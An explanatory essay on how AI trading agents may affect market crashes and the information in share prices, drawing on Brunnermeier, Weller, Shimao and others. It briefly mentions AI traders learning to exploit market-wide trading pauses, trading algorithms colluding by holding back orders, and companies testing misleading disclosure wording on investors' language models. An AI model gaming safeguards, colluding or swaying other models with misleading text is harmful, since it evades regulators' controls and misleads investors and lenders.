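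Brunnermeier also argues that AI traders could reduce the number of people willing to buy in a crash. Someone who buys after a fall has to believe the price has fallen too far. If AI agents caused the fall for reasons nobody can follow, people may hesitate to buy, because the price could fall further before it recovers. He calls his paper speculative and says the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh these risks.

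Evidence on whether AI agents behave alike is mixed. Brunnermeier cites a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms coordinated more than language models, which behaved unpredictably and differently from one another. Leading models often disagree about what a headline means for a share price, and hedge funds that use AI have moved together less than other hedge funds. But all the models that traded actively in Wang's tests favoured shares with good news and sold heavily when markets fell.

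The August 2007 losses also suggest that a crash doesn't require shared mistakes. The funds' strategy wasn't obviously wrong, since prices rebounded on Friday. The funds lost money because they held similar shares with borrowed money, and AI agents that all correctly identified the same price gap could have the same problem.

### Who buys in a crash

Arbitrage can also steady prices. The simulated strategy of 2007 buys shares that have just fallen and sells those that have just risen, so it works against sudden moves. Khandani and Lo suggest that the growth of such trading may partly explain why American share prices had become less volatile over the previous decade. They also expected volatility to rise when that money left.

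The deciding factor may be whether the buyers have borrowed. In the example of the five funds, if 450,000 people each had an agent with $10,000 of cash to invest, the agents could buy all $4.5 billion of shares, and no lender could force these investors to sell. Similarly, a trader who has paid in full for a basket of prediction market contracts can wait for settlement even if its price drops. Cheap analysis could therefore make markets steadier by bringing in patient investors, provided their agents don't sell when prices fall.

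Borrowing was already increasing before the sell-off of July 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026) summarises the Bank of England's view that leverage in equity markets had risen significantly since December 2025. AI agents that find small price gaps for heavily leveraged funds would add to this borrowing.

### Pauses, kill switches and limits

Breeden said the Bank is considering market-wide pauses or a "kill switch" to halt trading if faulty AI systems threaten financial stability. The five-second pause in 2010 worked well. But Brunnermeier warns that AI traders could learn to exploit pauses, for example by triggering one to shut out rivals or by preparing trades for when the market reopens.

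Brunnermeier is more sceptical of kill switches. A kill switch would leave a trader who has bought futures but not yet sold the matching shares with only half of the trade. Most market makers also use algorithms, so switching them off would remove much of the liquidity that other traders need. He would prefer a separate, slower market where people can continue trading if the fast one fails. Splitting the market would make trading more expensive on ordinary days, because each part would have fewer buyers and sellers.

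Automatic limits inside each firm are a cheaper way to protect against faulty software. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes. At a steady pace, it would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second, so a program enforcing that limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss.

Limits on borrowing would reduce forced sales but would also leave arbitrageurs with less money to close price gaps. Stricter capital rules for banks seem to have reduced the money available for arbitrage in currency markets.

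## What prices reveal when machines do the analysis

Many people use market prices without trading on them. A bank watches a borrower's share price for signs of trouble, and a company considers its own share price before building a factory. Even without a crash, cheap AI analysis could cause a lasting change in the information in prices. That would matter more to these users than a crash, which misleads them for a few days.

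A price can reflect unpublished facts as well as skilled interpretation of public ones. Suppose one trader visits a supplier and finds that a carmaker has doubled its orders. Another uses an AI model to work out from ten years of public accounts that the carmaker's repair costs are about to fall. Both buy shares and the price rises, but only the first trader's purchase adds an unpublished fact to the price. Someone who can't read accounts learns from both purchases, while someone who has already run the same AI analysis learns only from the first.

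### Two ways to measure it

*Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (Bai, Philippon and Savov, 2016) measures how much of the variation in companies' later earnings can be predicted from current share prices. It compares the later earnings of companies that look alike today but have different share prices. If companies priced one standard deviation above average, relative to their assets, earn 3 cents more per dollar of assets three years later, price informativeness is 3 cents. It would be zero if prices contained no information beyond current earnings.

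Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, asks how much of a company's earnings news is in the share price before the company announces it. If a share rises 2 per cent in the month before the announcement and another 3 per cent when the company announces, 40 per cent of the news was already in the price.

Neither measure separates new facts from interpretation, because an investor can predict earnings either by visiting a supplier or by reading old accounts cleverly. The two measures also cover different periods, and a market could become quicker to anticipate next month's announcement but worse at judging which companies will prosper in five years.

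### What has happened to informativeness

Bai and colleagues found that since 1960, American share prices have become better at predicting earnings three to five years ahead. Most of the improvement came from growth companies, companies with many institutional owners, and companies whose shares trade heavily or have options. Bai and colleagues cite figures by Kenneth French showing that spending on working out the right prices rose from 0.3 to 1 per cent of American national income over part of that period. The result depends on the choice of companies and method. In a first draft, Bai, Philippon and Savov (2013) used share and bond prices to forecast earnings and found no improvement since 1960.

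Maryam Farboodi, Adrien Matray, Laura Veldkamp and Venky Venkateswaran found that prices had become more informative for companies in the S&P 500 but not across the market as a whole. They explain this by arguing that data about a larger company are worth more, because an investor can put more money behind a conclusion. As the largest growth companies grew, investors directed more of their computing power at them. AI agents might reverse some of this by making small companies worth analysing too.

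*Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?*, a socialscience.international article on research at the business school HEC Paris, argues that long-term information matters more than short-term information for directing money to the right places. For example, money leaves industries exposed to climate risk only as fast as their share prices reflect that risk. Olivier Dessaint, Laurent Frésard and Thierry Foucault found that new sources such as social media improved analysts' short-term forecasts, while their long-term forecasts got worse. When short-term information becomes easier to get, analysts have a reason to spend less time on the long term.

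### Algorithms and the news before an announcement

Weller studied 54,879 stock-quarters using SEC trading data. Prices contained 9 to 13 per cent less information in the month before earnings announcements where algorithmic trading was one standard deviation more active. If prices usually reflected 40 per cent of the earnings news before the announcement, that would reduce the share to about 35 or 36 per cent.

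Researchers can't directly see which orders come from algorithms. *Tick Size Tolls* (2018) lists the four signs they use instead: many trades of fewer than 100 shares, many orders per trade, many cancellations per trade, and a small average trade size. These signs are imperfect, and algorithms may trade more in stocks that differ from others in ways that also affect how early the news arrives.

Gider, Schmickler and Westheide (2021), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness*, avoided part of this problem by comparing whole stock markets. High-frequency traders arrived at 13 exchanges at different times, from early 2003 in the United States and Germany to 2009 in India. Five Asian exchanges, where taxes, fees or rules kept such traders out, served as the comparison group. After the traders arrived, the Bai measure fell relative to markets without them, by at least half a standard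 deviation for earnings two or more years ahead and by about 0.71 standard deviations for earnings five years ahead. Mutual funds also traded less actively, and their holdings came to resemble the market as a whole, as if their managers were doing less research on individual companies.

The arrival dates of high-frequency trading are estimates, and two dating methods differ by two years for London. The findings are compatible with the long rise in price informativeness that Bai and colleagues report, because American prices could have become more informative over half a century and still be less informative than they would have been without high-frequency trading.

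Liyan Yang and Haoxiang Zhu modelled one way fast traders discourage research. Suppose an analyst learns that a share is worth $10 more than its price and plans to buy 50,000 shares during the day. After the first 10,000, a program detects the pattern and buys too, so the analyst pays more for the rest. In response, the analyst disguises the orders, which makes the price less informative, and does less research in future.

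This evidence comes from programs that react to orders and quotes. An AI agent that reads company accounts could add information that those programs did not use. It could still discourage research by taking part of the profit that used to pay for it.

### Shallow signals and deep research

In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, cheaper information makes prices more accurate until every trader is informed. Jérôme Dugast and Thierry Foucault showed in 2018 that cheaper information can also make prices less accurate. If raw, imprecise information becomes cheap enough, traders may stop paying for the accurate, processed kind.

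In a simplified example, satellite pictures of car parks suggest that a retailer's sales are up. The pictures are right 80 per cent of the time. The share is worth $110 if they are right and $100 if they are wrong. A researcher can find out whether they are right by surveying the shops for $5,000, and can trade 1,000 shares before the price adjusts.

If nobody trades on the pictures, the price is $100. The survey earns $10 a share four times in five, or $8,000 on average. It is worth doing, and the price ends up correct.

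If the pictures are cheap, traders act on them at once and the price goes to $108. The researcher now earns $2 a share when the pictures are right and, by selling short, $8 when they are wrong. The average gain is $3,200, which is less than the survey costs, so nobody does the survey and the price stays at $108. The pictures make the price more accurate at first, but it ends up less accurate than it would have been without them.

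The result depends on how reliable the shallow signal is and how much deep research costs. If the pictures were right only 30 per cent of the time, trading on them would raise the value of the survey from $3,000 to $4,200, because the researcher could also profit from the other traders' mistakes. If AI agents could do the survey by phone for $1,000, it would be profitable in both cases. Research that someone has to do in person is the most likely to become unprofitable.

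### Why better forecasts can weaken private clues

Shimao, whose model appeared in November 2026, starts with investors who all have the same public record of past prices, payouts and economic indicators. Each also has a private, imperfect clue about the asset's value. A more capable AI gets more out of the public record but has no access to secrets. The number of extra units an investor buys when the private clue improves by one unit is

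β/(γ*v*),

where β is how much the clue raises the investor's forecast, *v* is the variance of the payoff that remains after forecasting, and γ is risk aversion.

Better public analysis lowers β, because the AI has already predicted part of what the clue would reveal. It also lowers *v*, which encourages investors to take larger positions. The net effect depends on which falls faster. Let *P* be the uncertainty about the asset's value that remains after the public analysis and a look at the price. Suppose the clue's error and the unpredictable part of the payoff each have a variance of 1, and γ is 1. Then β = *P*/(*P* + 1) and *v* = 1 + *P*/(*P* + 1). Shimao compares these two cases:

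| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining uncertainty, *P* | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Weight on the private clue, β | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Forecast variance, *v* | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Units bought per unit of good private news | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The weight falls by 60 per cent but the variance falls by only 20 per cent, because no analysis can remove the unpredictable part of the payoff. If that part were zero, the two effects would cancel exactly. If every investor upgraded, orders based on private news would halve while noise trading stayed the same. The precision with which the price reveals private news varies with the square of those orders, so that precision would fall to a quarter of its previous level.

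Shimao proves that precision can't rise in the first round of trading after such an upgrade, and falls if the upgrade improves forecasts. The theorem assumes the clue is about whatever drives the payoff, and that each AI gives the clue a fixed weight and uses a fixed estimate of risk. In a counterexample Shimao constructs, where the weight and the risk estimate vary with economic conditions, a better forecast raises average precision.

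### Who learns what from the same price

Less new information in the price doesn't make it less useful to everyone. Let *F* be what a simple program can extract from the public record and *U* what a powerful one can, including everything in *F*. Write *I*(θ; *p* | *F*) for how much the price *p* reduces uncertainty about the value θ for someone who already has *F*. Then

*I*(θ; *p* | *F*) = *I*(θ; *p* | *U*) + [*I*(θ; *U* | *F*) − *I*(θ; *U* | *F*, *p*)].

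The term before the bracket is what the user of the powerful program learns from the price, beyond what the program can work out from public information. The bracket is the powerful program's lead before anyone looks at the price, minus its lead afterwards. When the bracket is positive, the price reveals some of the powerful program's work.

The equation always holds, but the bracket can be negative. Suppose an index fund has to buy a company's shares, and only the powerful program can work out from published rules how many. The purchase has no bearing on the company's value, but it moves the price. The user of the powerful program can subtract the purchase's effect on the price and learn more from what is left than the other user can, so the price widens the gap between them.

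Shimao then calculated results for a market with eight hidden economic conditions and two groups of investors. The larger group, 55 per cent of the total, switched from using only the latest public figures to also using those from three earlier periods. The other group did not switch.

| | Before the upgrade | After it, with old trading rules | After everyone retrains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision of new private information in the price | 2.47 | 2.26 | 2.07 |
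| Reduction in a limited observer's error from seeing the price | 30% | 42% | 38% |
| Reduction in an advanced observer's error from seeing the price | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| Benefit to one more investor of upgrading | 0.0233 | 0.0061 | 0.0102 |

The error here is the standard deviation of what the observer still doesn't know about θ. After everyone retrains, the price gives an advanced observer about 13 per cent less information, measured as in the equation, and a limited observer about 36 per cent more. The benefit of upgrading falls by more than half, because the price already contains much of the analysis the upgrade would perform.

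The advanced observer loses much less than the limited observer gains. Once they have seen the price, the limited observer's remaining error is 12 per cent smaller than before the upgrade, and the advanced observer's is just under 3 per cent larger. These figures come from one invented economy, but the directions of the effects seem robust within this family of models. Shimao tried 180 settings, and all three effects appeared in all 147 where the calculation reached a stable market.

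Much of the loss of new information comes from investors who keep the old AI. Precision falls from 2.26 to 1.99 when only these investors retrain after the upgrade, but barely changes, at 2.27, when only the upgraded investors retrain. The price has become a better guide for investors with the old AI, so they rely less on their own clues.

Society may not benefit when investors trade more on their private information. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2025), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, conclude that as information gets cheaper, traders collect more of it than is efficient and trade too much on what they privately know. They find that taxes based on the price and each trader's own volume can't generally correct both problems. Taxes could correct both if they depended on total trading volume, or if the authorities could verify who had acquired information.

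### Neural networks, company earnings and language models

Shimao's theorems assume ideal learning, so simulations with neural networks test them under less ideal conditions. On average, larger networks forecast better, and the price carried less new private information when they were first deployed. But for each of two network designs, precision fell in two of three training runs and rose in the other.

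In a longer simulation, the networks traded, learned from the prices they had produced, and traded again. Once the larger network had spread through one group of investors, seeing the price improved a limited observer's dividend forecast by 12.4 per cent more than before, and an advanced observer's by 6.8 per cent less. The benefit of upgrading fell by 44 per cent. The limited observer's advantage grew and the benefit of upgrading fell in all three training runs.

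Shimao tested whether prices help a limited forecaster more than an advanced one. Two statistical models predicted how far American companies' next earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts, in 58,807 cases from 2018 to 2025. The limited model used 14 publicly available numbers, while the advanced model used 54 and a more flexible method. Adding the current share price, the company's market value and the latest monthly return cut the limited model's mean squared error by 0.60 per cent and the advanced model's by 0.14 per cent. The limited model improved more in seven of the eight years.

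Both improvements are small, although together they closed about 15 per cent of the gap between the models. Investors may already have done some of the richer analysis. When companies announced their earnings, share prices reacted at most about 28 per cent as much, per unit, to the part of the surprise that only the richer model had predicted as to the part it had missed. But prices hadn't drifted detectably in the predicted direction in the weeks before. Investors may have known earlier, or may have thought those earnings mattered less for the company's value.

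In the last test, Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol anonymous financial figures for 50 cases from 2017 to 2021, along with a fictional research note that predicted either a bad or a good earnings surprise. The difference between a model's two forecasts shows how strongly it responds to the note. When the figures included past share returns, GPT-6.1 Sol responded about 6 per cent less than GPT-5.2, and responded less in 42 of the 50 cases. Without the returns, the gap was about half as large.

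This fits the theory that a better analyst of public data has less need for a private clue. But both models responded more strongly to the note when they also had the returns, even though the extra public data should have left less for the note to explain. The models were also trained differently, so better analysis is only one possible reason for the gap.

This work includes no data on real investors adopting AI, so the claim that adoption leaves fewer new facts in prices rests on theorems and simulations. Field studies by Weller and by Gider and colleagues found a similar effect, but from older technology and through a different mechanism.

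### Managers and lenders

A company's managers usually know its accounts better than any outside program does, so they learn little from a price that reflects an AI's reading of those accounts. They can learn from a price that reflects facts outsiders have, such as falling demand among a competitor's customers. Managers are therefore more like Shimao's advanced observer, who learns less from prices as AI spreads.

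In a doctoral thesis at Duke University, Yan (2019) found that with more algorithmic trading, companies' investment responded less to their share prices and their operating performance later worsened. Yan attributes this to algorithms discouraging research by other traders, which left managers with less to learn from the price. Managers could also have paid less attention to the price for other reasons.

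Yadav (2015), in *How Algorithmic Trading Undermines Efficiency in Capital Markets*, points out that securities regulation also widely treats prices as a sign of whether investors' money is going to good uses, and argues that algorithmic trading makes them a less reliable one.

A small lender without its own analysts may gain when machines do the analysis, because a borrower's share price would reflect more of what an expert could learn from the borrower's accounts. A large bank with good models would gain less. Both would need to watch for risks that the accounts don't show, such as a customer about to cancel a contract. A steady share price is weaker evidence against such risks if fewer traders look for them, or if the traders who find them trade less on what they know. It would be weaker still if trading algorithms held back their orders, as they did in the collusion experiments.

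### Forecasters and AI systems trained on prices

A forecaster who combines an AI analysis with the share price can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose an AI analysis of a company's accounts predicts earnings of 60 cents a share, with a standard error of 4 cents, and the share price also implies 60 cents. If the two estimates were independent and equally accurate, their average would have a standard error of about 2.8 cents. If the price is at that level because other traders ran the same analysis, the error is still 4 cents, and a forecaster who treats the estimates as independent will be too confident. The risk grows as more traders use the same few models.

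An AI system trained on past prices has learned how much to rely on them from a period when they contained a different mix of facts and interpretation. Retraining helps only partly, because the retrained systems' trades change prices again. In Shimao's neural markets, none of nine simulations had settled down after twelve rounds of retraining. Some quantities stabilised when every round reused the same random events, but they kept drifting when the data were new.

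### Companies that write for machines

Shimao's model treats the public record as given, but companies write much of it and know that programs read it. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang found that American companies whose filings attract more automated downloads make those filings easier for machines to process. After researchers published a list in 2011 of words that count as negative in financial text, these companies also used fewer of those words.

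A language model is harder to fool than a word list, but a company can test a draft on the same models its investors use. Suppose it has lost its largest customer and describes this as "a broader customer base". If the popular models rate the passage as mildly good news, many agents buy and the price rises to, say, $2 above what the share is worth. Anyone who knows about the lost customer can then profit by selling. Misleading disclosure would therefore make it more profitable to find facts outside the public record, which works against the crowding-out in Shimao's model. A small lender relying on the share price would also be relying partly on the company's own wording.
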